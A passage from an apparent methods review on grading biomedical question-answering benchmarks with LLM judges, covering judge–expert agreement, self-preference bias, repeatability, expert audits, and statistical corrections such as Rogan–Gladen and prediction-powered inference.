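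The judge that missed 10% of the errors had the lowest chance-corrected agreement with the experts on that task, because it raised many false alarms. Other judges found as few as 13% of the errors.

More detailed prompts did not reliably make the models better judges. Adding explicit rules for each rating scale made every model's ratings less accurate. Worked examples improved several models' ratings and made all six better at choosing between summaries, but no type of prompt improved any model's performance on all three tasks.

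English-language studies have reported better results on some clinical tasks. Pakull and colleagues cite one in which a judge model agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of decisions about whether individual statements were supported, while the two clinicians who agreed most often did so on 88.5%. Checking one statement resembles grading a BioASQ factoid answer much more than rating a whole discharge summary does.

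### Why the results differ so much

In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 studies published up to February 2026. Among the studies that checked their judges against people, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied substantially by task. Answer length explains part of this variation. In hand checks by Chen and colleagues and by Nananukul and Kejriwal, agreement on MedQA-style answers was between 94.5% and 98%, higher than the agreement between physicians in MedQADE. Many of those answers were easy to compare with a short reference, though the expert whose checks produced the 98% figure could also see the judge's reasoning.

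A reference answer also makes a large difference. Yim and colleagues varied the number of doctors' answers that the judge received:

| Judge and topic | No reference | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, skin conditions | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, skin conditions | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o, wounds | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, wounds | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.37 |

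Giving the judge one reference answer more than doubled its correlation with experts on skin conditions. Further references helped on wounds but not consistently on skin conditions, possibly because the dermatologists' answers varied so much. PubMedQA, MedQA and BioASQ all supply reference answers, so results from judges without them understate how well a judge can perform on these benchmarks.

The format of a response can affect how accurately a judge model scores it. Laskar, Jahan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Automatic Evaluation of Large Language Models (LLMs) in Biomedical Relation Extraction*, tested eight judges on the output of five models across three datasets. Relation extraction means identifying how the biomedical entities in a text are connected, such as which drug interacts with which. The judges' accuracy was usually below 50%, mainly because the five models did not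 write the relations in a standard format. When the models had to use a structured format, the judges' accuracy rose by about 15% on average.

The same problem could arise with BioASQ's list questions, where a response can also contain many items in any layout. Judge models may need the items in a fixed format almost as much as a string-matching program does.

Some poor results come from older models. In *Using Large Language Models to Evaluate Biomedical Query-Focused Summarisation*, Hijazi, Mollá and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 rate paragraph answers from BioASQ on the same four criteria as the competition's experts. With a basic prompt, its average correlation with the experts was 0.26, little or no better than ROUGE-2 (0.24) and a version of BERTScore built for scientific text (0.26). Asking it to explain its ratings did not help, and giving it six examples slightly lowered the average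 correlation.

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on earlier expert ratings raised the correlation to 0.43. GPT-4 reached 0.42 when it also received the fine-tuned model's ratings and two simple measures of repetition and readability. On precision and recall combined, the two methods reached 0.51 and 0.50. But when GPT-4 chose the better of two answers, it matched the experts only 61% of the time (κ of 0.31). All the answers came from one team's systems, which performed in the middle to top range of the competition. A narrow range of quality tends to lower correlations, so the judge models might have done better on answers of more varied quality.

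Newer judges have improved on short answers. In MedQADE, κ rose from 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.69 for Gemini 3 Flash on the same questions, although the confidence intervals overlap. A recent model can still perform poorly, as GPT-5.1's low sensitivity on the French answers shows. The 2024 result is therefore a poor guide to how well current judges score BioASQ's names and yes/no answers, but Pakull and colleagues' 2026 results are a reason to remain cautious about using judges for BioASQ's paragraph answers.

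### Do judges favour their own answers?

A judge that favors answers from its own model or model family can distort a ranking even when its average agreement with experts is high. Philipp and colleagues compared each judge's verdicts on its own model's answers with the verdicts of judges from other families on the same answers. Of the five models used as both answerer and judge, four rated their own answers more favorably than the other judges did, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points, and Qwen3-4B rated its own less favorably, by 4.4 points. The judge was also more favorable in five of six comparisons within a model family.

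Because the judges graded identical answers, differences in answer quality cannot explain these results, but general leniency might. A judge that accepted 10 points more of every model's answers would score +10 on this test without favouring itself. A cleaner test would subtract each judge's leniency toward other families' answers, or measure the judge's errors against the physicians' verdicts.

Pakull and colleagues found a bias toward model-written text that self-recognition could not easily explain. Their judges compared discharge summaries by doctors with summaries by a Qwen model, in both orders. When reversing the order changed a judge's choice, the change favoured the model's summary more often than the doctor's. All six judges showed this bias, including ones from other companies, and several showed it more strongly than the Qwen model that had written the summaries. MedGemma 27B,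 a medical model, showed the strongest bias. The researchers suggest that the judges all tend to favour the style of model-written text.

Experts preferred the doctor's summary in 84.6% of comparisons and the model's in 7.4%, with the rest tied. The researchers then used gpt-oss-120b as the judge in place of the experts, and it chose the doctor's summary in 66.3% of comparisons and the model's in 33.7%.

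Results from Yim and colleagues fit either explanation. When GPT-4o judged English answers about wounds, it gave its own answers an average score of 0.61 and doctors' answers 0.55. Human experts preferred the doctors' answers, scoring them 0.98 and GPT-4o's 0.86. But ROUGE-L and BLEU, another word-overlap measure, also scored GPT-4o's answers higher, and neither measure takes authorship into account. GPT-4o also had an advantage because the researchers compared its answers with three references and the doctors' answers with only two.

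The evidence that judge models share a preference for model-like writing is therefore stronger than the evidence that they recognise their own writing. A shared preference would do less harm on the benchmarks discussed here, where models usually write all the answers, than in a comparison between models and doctors. It could still favour models that write polished, expansive answers over those that give only a name.

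### Whether a judge repeats its verdicts

A judge model that gives the same answer different scores when it grades it again cannot agree fully with any expert. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) used a 20-billion-parameter open-weight model to score answers to consumer-health questions from 0 to 1. To test the model's consistency, Buskila had it grade 22 answers from the MedQuAD dataset and 25 from MedicationQA five times each. The test–retest reliability was 0.94 on MedQuAD and 0.69 on MedicationQA.

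The intraclass correlation estimates the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between answers. A value of 0.69 means that roughly 31% of the variation on MedicationQA came from the judge scoring the same answer differently on different runs. By the standard formula, averaging five runs would raise the reliability to about 0.92. The 0.69 estimate is uncertain because it is based on only 25 answers. In the main experiment, the judge returned no readable score for 5.2% of the MedQuAD responses and 2.9% of the MedicationQA responses.

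Repeatability can depend on the task as well as the judge. In Pakull and colleagues' error-detection task, gpt-oss-120b was the most consistent judge, with an average disagreement between runs of 6.5%. On the rating task, it varied much more between runs than two of the Qwen models. Training de Oliveira and colleagues' small judge narrowed the gap between how often it was right at least once in three runs and how often it was right in all three, from 8 points to 5.

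Exact match had no such variation in Buskila's study, but it gave all 5,000 responses a score of 0, so it could not distinguish between the models. The judge's average scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.76. The judge could also separate answers that token F1, a measure of word overlap, ranked wrongly. On a question about the genes behind hereditary multiple osteochondromas, an inherited bone disease, one model named the wrong gene but had a higher token F1 than a model that named the right ones. The judge gave the wrong answer an average of 0.00 and the right answer 0.92.

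Another case shows that a stable score can still be a poor one when the reference answer is very narrow. The question was whether alprazolam, an anxiety drug, can lower blood pressure. The reference answer contained only a finding that it worked as well as a blood-pressure drug in emergency patients with very high blood pressure. The judge gave Gemma 3 4B an average of 0.83 for answering yes, which matched the reference. It gave GPT-4.1 nano an average of 0.04 for the more cautious answer that doctors do not typically use alprazolam to treat high blood pressure.

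## Choosing a grader and reporting its score

The right grader depends on the form of the answer and the purpose of the score. String comparison can usually grade a one-letter answer without a judge model, but it can't grade a paragraph on its own. The purpose determines how much checking the grader needs, because a grading error that hardly affects a ranking of systems could matter greatly in a claim about patient care.

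### Choosing by the form of the answer

| Answer | Main grader | What to add | What would change the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label or letter | Exact match on the extracted label | A judge that classifies unreadable replies without seeing the reference | Many parse failures, or replies in prose |
| Named entity | Exact match with an alias list, then a judge for the rest | An expert check of answers accepted at each stage | An alias list that experts have already extended for these systems |
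| List | F1, with each item matched separately | A judge that pairs leftover items with reference items | An incomplete reference list |
| Paragraph | Experts on a sample, a judge on the full set | Separate scores for correctness and completeness | Weak agreement between the judge and the experts |

For lists, the judge should only mark which items match, and a program should then calculate F1. A judge that grades a whole list as right or wrong also has to set how many missing items, such as genes, make the list wrong.

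Embedding scores are a weak main grader for free text. *Overview of the ClinIQLink 2025 Shared Task on Medical Question-Answering* (Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman, 2025) describes a competition that scored fixed answers by accuracy, lists by F1, and free text by a similarity score based partly on embeddings. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 79.6% on multiple choice and one with 1 billion scored 37.9%, but their similarity scores on short answers were 0.235 and 0.181 out of 1. The organisers concluded that their automatic scores could not separate the best free-text answers from mediocre ones, and had medical students rank the answers instead.

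Experts need different instructions for rating different aspects of an answer, such as correctness and relevance. In *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six physicians rated 300 answers to patients' questions. Their chance-corrected agreement on correctness was 0.74 for whole answers and about 0.9 for single sentences. Their agreement on relevance was 0.71 for whole answers but only about 0.3 for single sentences. Rating six sentences took almost twice as long as rating the whole answer, but rating three gave similar results to rating six at about half the cost.

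### Choosing by the purpose of the score

Evaluators comparing systems should use the same grader and prompt for all of them. A judge model should preferably come from a company whose models are not in the comparison. Experts should also check some answers from every system, because a judge can be stricter with one system than with another. If the judge's error rates clearly differ between systems, the experts' verdicts are a safer basis for the ranking than the judge's raw scores.

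When tracking one system over time, the grader's stability matters most, so exact match is the better choice, or a saved copy of an open-weight judge model if the answers need a judge. The evaluator should keep every response so that a new judge can regrade the old ones. If a new version of the system writes differently, such as by giving longer answers, experts should check the judge's grades again, even if the judge has not changed.

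To test whether a system follows a required format, the evaluator should use exact match without tolerant extraction or, better, the program that will read the output in practice. A judge model can then grade the failures to show how many contained the right answer in the wrong form, but those answers should still count as format failures.

A clinical claim needs expert review, whatever the form of the answer. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) reviews judge models in healthcare and concludes that they should support clinicians rather than replace them. In one study it cites, judges agreed with experts 97.6% of the time on whether an answer fitted the scientific consensus, but only 68.2% of the time on whether it left something out. A good judge can reduce the number of answers that experts must read. They should concentrate on the answers the judge accepts,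 because accepting a wrong answer is the most dangerous error.

### Two-stage grading with a check on both stages

For named entities, two-stage grading usually gives the best balance of cost and accuracy:

1. Extract and normalise the answer, but keep decimal points, units and letter case wherever they affect the meaning.
2. Accept any answer that equals a name on the alias list.
3. Send the rest to a judge, with the question, the reference answer and its aliases.
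4. Have an expert read a random sample of the answers accepted in step 2, plus as many as possible of those that involve doses or gene symbols.
5. Add any synonyms the expert confirms to the alias list, and regrade every system with the new list.

Step 4 is easy to skip because a string match looks certain. In the earlier example, exact match accepted 528 of 1,000 responses, and three of the 528 were wrong. If an expert read 100 of the 528 and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, 16 wrongly accepted responses would raise the score by 1.6 points.

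### How to audit a judge

An audit compares the graders' verdicts with those of experts on a sample of responses. The two graders' verdicts divide the responses into four groups, and the experts should read some from each. If they read only the disagreements, they will miss wrong answers that both graders accepted and correct ones that both rejected.

*Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) uses this kind of design for administrative texts, grouping them by how three models voted and sampling each group with known probabilities. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) includes every output in the small groups that a strict or loose string rule flagged, but only a random sample of the large remainder.

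The table applies the same idea to the 1,000-response example, using 200 expert verdicts. The last column scales each result up to the size of its cell.

| Accepted by | Responses | Read by experts | Found correct | Estimated correct in the cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both graders | 523 | 45 | 45 | 523 |
| Judge only | 172 | 70 | 59 | 145 |
| Exact match only | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither | 300 | 80 | 8 | 30 |
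| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 117 | 703 |

The judge accepted an estimated 668 of the 703 correct responses, so its sensitivity is 95.0%. It also accepted about 27 of the 297 wrong ones, a false acceptance rate of 9.1%. Exact match has a sensitivity of 75.1%, and the audit found no wrong responses that it had accepted.

Without the scaling step, the judge's sensitivity would appear to be 88.9% (104 of the 117 correct responses in the sample) and its false acceptance rate 13.3% (11 of 83). Those figures are too pessimistic because the sample deliberately includes a large share of the disputed responses. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), which spread its audit evenly across models and score levels, warns that its agreement figures describe the audit sample and not the whole benchmark.

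The sample also missed the three wrong responses that both graders had accepted, because the experts read only 45 of the 523 responses in that cell. Finding no errors in 45 responses is weak evidence that there are none in the cell. A standard allowance for small samples, which adds one imaginary correct response and one imaginary wrong one to each sampled cell, gives a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 16% for the judge's false acceptance rate. Most of that uncertainty comes from the largest cell, so an evaluator who mainly wants to know this rate should read more of the responses that both graders accepted.

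*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends allocating fewer human reviews to groups where the judge is reliable. A small pilot can show which groups those are, but every group still needs a random sample.

The experts should not see the judge's verdict or which model wrote the answer. In the audit for *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (2026), two people graded 60 general-knowledge answers without seeing the judge's verdicts and then resolved their disagreements. The judge accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10 of the 26 correct ones. All 10 were paraphrases, aliases or answers in equivalent units, which a judge should handle better than exact match.

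The evaluator must finish the judge's prompt before the audit begins. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, advises against even informal changes based on the audited answers, because they make the judge look more accurate on those answers than it is on the rest. The answers used to develop the prompt should include wrong ones. Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, chose the prompt that gave the highest scores to reworded reference answers. This method favours lenient prompts, so it needs a second test on bad answers. The team ran that test too.

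### Correcting the judge's score

If an evaluator knows a judge's error rates, rearranging the earlier equation for observed accuracy gives an estimate of true accuracy:

true accuracy = (observed accuracy − false acceptance rate) / (sensitivity − false acceptance rate)

With the example's true rates, this gives

(0.695 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) = 0.595 / 0.85 = 0.70

The exact-match score is much lower, but correcting it gives the same result: (0.528 − 0.01) / (0.75 − 0.01) = 0.70. This formula is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

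An audit that covers all four cells already gives an estimate of accuracy, in this case 703 correct responses out of 1,000, or 70.3%. Putting the audit's own error rates into the correction formula only reproduces that figure. The correction is useful when the evaluator applies those rates to other responses, such as those from a later run of the same system.

### What 200 audited answers do to the interval

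The corrected score is less certain than the raw score appears to be, because the error rates are estimates. Suppose experts read a simple random sample of 200 of the 1,000 responses and find 140 correct and 60 wrong. The judge accepts 133 of the correct responses, 6 of the wrong ones, and 556 of the other 800 (69.5%).

Lee and colleagues, whose break-even formula appeared earlier, combine the uncertainty from both sources:

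variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + θ² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ + (1 − θ)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀] / (*s* − *f*)²

Here *p* is the judge's acceptance rate on the *n* unaudited responses, θ is the corrected accuracy, *s* is sensitivity and *f* is the false acceptance rate. The audit contains *m*₁ correct and *m*₀ wrong responses. The 95% interval is θ plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
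|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw score, ignoring its errors | 69.5% | 66.3% to 72.7% |
| Correction, if the error rates were known exactly | 70.0% | 66.2% to 73.8% |
| Correction, with error rates from the 200 audited responses | 70.0% | 64.5% to 75.5% |
| Experts' 200 verdicts alone | 70.0% | 63.6% to 76.4% |

The interval widens from 6.4 points to 11.0. This is only slightly narrower than the interval from the experts' verdicts alone, so the judge's 800 extra verdicts add little information under this method.

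With a weaker judge, the experts' verdicts alone would be more precise. If a judge is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers, the formula from Lee and colleagues implies that it must be right at least 87% of the time to improve on the experts when 70% of the answers are correct, and at least 93% of the time when 90% are correct. Both thresholds are minimums because they assume an unlimited supply of judge verdicts. The team tested seven judges on people's preferences between chatbot replies, and none was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

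### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) usually gives a narrower interval from the same data. It measures how far the judge's average differs from the experts' average on the audited responses, then adds that difference to the judge's score on the others:

PPI estimate = judge's score on unaudited responses + (experts' score − judge's score on audited responses)

In the example, the experts accept 70.0% of the audited responses and the judge accepts 69.5%, so the estimate is 69.5 + (70.0 − 69.5) = 70.0%. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they predict the experts' verdicts poorly. The formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) give a 95% interval of 65.2% to 74.8% for PPI and 65.8% to 74.2% for PPI++.

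PPI++ has a much larger advantage over the Rogan–Gladen correction when the judge is poor, because the correction then divides by a number close to zero. Chen, Lu and their co-authors tested the methods on people's choices between pairs of chatbot replies, using human verdicts for a tenth of each set (41 to 49 pairs). The judges were only slightly to moderately better than chance. On average, 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with the Rogan–Gladen correction and 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++. The judges' raw scores were sometimes so biased that intervals computed from them never contained the true figure.

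Arawjo gives a formula for how many expert verdicts the combined data are worth:

effective number = *m* / [1 − ρ²(1 − *m*/*N*)]

Here *m* is the number of audited responses, *N* is the total, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. In the example, ρ² is 0.72, so the 200 expert verdicts are worth about 468. Arawjo advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and not using a judge below about 0.2. The best judge in the French study described earlier had a correlation of 0.45 (ρ² = 0.20), so expert verdicts on 200 of 1,000 responses would be worth only about 239.

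Arawjo also recommends at least 30 expert verdicts per system, with 15 as an absolute minimum. The audited responses must be a random sample, and to compare systems, experts must judge every system's answers to the same questions. Sampling separately from each system's four cells gives better estimates of the error rates, but usually means that the experts no longer judge all systems on the same questions. If the evaluator uses earlier results to choose which answers to audit next, the standard formulas no longer hold, and more specialised methods are needed, such as the one in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026).

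A judge model's scores need correction even when the judge agrees closely with experts. In one of Arawjo's simulations, where the judge had a κ of 0.81, uncorrected tests found a nonexistent difference between systems about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. This can happen when the judge's few errors mostly favour the same system.

PPI can give the wrong estimate if a system's accuracy has changed since the audit. Suppose the audited responses come from an older version of the system that was right 50% of the time. The judge would score that version at 52.5%, so PPI would subtract 2.5 points from the new version's 69.5% and report 67.0% instead of 70.0%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 70.0%, provided that the judge's error rates had not changed. PPI++ is better when the audit covers the same responses as the score, but Rogan–Gladen may be better when an evaluator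 has to reuse an old audit.

### When correction makes a comparison worse

Reusing one system's error rates for another is risky. Suppose models A and B are both right 70% of the time. The judge has a false acceptance rate of 10% for both, but its sensitivity is 95% for A and 85% for B, perhaps because B writes very short answers. The judge then scores A at 69.5% and B at 62.5%. Correcting B's score with A's error rates gives

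(0.625 − 0.10) / 0.85 = 61.8%

The correction has increased a false difference from 7.0 points to 8.2. With B's own rates, the result is 0.525 / 0.75 = 70%.

The same problem occurred with real data in Fiedler's biology comparison. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points ahead of Qwen 2.5 7B, but two judges' raw scores put it about 12 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates increased the deficit to 33.0 points for one judge and 21.8 for the other. Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the intervals were about 100 points wide. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at 14.9 and 13.7 points.

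A shared correction can mislead even when error rates look similar. On mathematics questions, Gemma's true lead was 0.3 points, and the judges' error rates for the two models were not clearly different. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 and 5.7 points behind, with intervals that excluded a tie. Evaluators should therefore audit each model separately and avoid declaring a winner when the difference is small. If the judge barely distinguishes one model's correct answers from its wrong ones, the best solution is to use a better judge or collect more expert verdicts.

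### What to report

A reader should be able to work out how much of a score depends on the grader. A full account includes:

- exact-match and judge scores for the same responses, with the number of responses in each of the four cells;
- the extraction and normalisation rules, and the source and date of the alias list;
- the number of responses without an extractable answer and of judge replies without a readable verdict, and how each affected the score;
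- the judge's exact version, settings and full prompt, and whether it saw the reference answer;
- the number of times the tested model answered each question and the judge graded each answer, with the variation between runs;
- who carried out the audit, how they chose the answers, how often they agreed, and the judge's error rates for each model;
- the corrected accuracy and the method of correction;
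- paired intervals for the grading gap and for differences between models;
- any change in the ranking when the grader changes.

Extraction failures should be reported separately because they can look like a lack of knowledge. In Colelough and colleagues' results, Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 0% on both multiple-choice and true/false questions, although guessing would get about half of the true/false questions right. Its similarity scores on some free-text tasks were close to those of the leading models. The zeros almost certainly come from its output format or the parser.

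Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues set a good example on several of these items. They named a dated version of the judge (gpt-4o-2024-08-06), reported a synonym-aware word-overlap score alongside the judge's, and ran each model five times on every question. An evaluator should average the five runs on each question before calculating an interval, because repeated runs do not count as independent questions. The team's clinicians checked only nine answers, chosen to cover a range of quality, so the check cannot provide reliable error rates.

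Paired intervals use the fact that both scores come from the same responses. For the grading gap,

standard error = √[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*N*] / *N*

where *b* is the number of responses that only the judge accepts and *c* is the number that only exact match accepts. With 172 and 5 in the example, the gap is 16.7 points, with a 95% interval of 14.3 to 19.1. Treating the two scores as independent would make the interval almost twice as wide. The same formula works for two models on the same questions, with *b* and *c* as the numbers of questions that only one of them gets right.

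The following sample paragraph uses invented results. Model A is the model from the 1,000-response example.

> Models A and B answered the same 1,000 open-ended questions once each. Model A scored 52.8% under exact match and 69.5% under the judge, and Model B scored 56.1% and 66.0%. The grading gap was 16.7 points for Model A (95% interval 14.3 to 19.1) and 9.9 points for Model B (7.8 to 12.0). Exact match used SQuAD normalisation, except that it kept decimal points, and an alias list dated 1 October 2026. It counted 12 responses from Model A and four from Model B as wrong because they had no extractable answer. The judge was Judge J, version 2026-09-15, at temperature 0. Its input was the question, the response, the reference answer and the aliases, and the appendix contains its full prompt. All its replies had a readable verdict. Across three grading runs, 1.4% of its verdicts changed,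 and the scores here come from the first run. Two physicians graded 200 responses from each model without seeing the earlier verdicts. The sample covered all four combinations of exact-match and judge verdicts. The physicians agreed on 91% of the responses, and a third physician settled the rest. The judge's sensitivity was 95.0% for Model A (93 to 97) and 95.1% for Model B (93 to 98). Its false acceptance rate was 9.1% for Model A (2 to 16) and 4.9% for Model B (0 to 11). After weighting, the audit estimate of accuracy on these 1,000 questions was 70.3% for Model A (67.4 to 73.2) and 67.8% for Model B (64.9 to 70.6). The ranking depended on the grader. Model B led by 3.3 points under exact match (paired interval −0.2 to 6.8), and Model A led by 3.5 points under the judge (0.3 to 6.7). In the audit, Model A led by 2.5 points (−1.5 to 6.6), so these results do not establish which model is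 more accurate.
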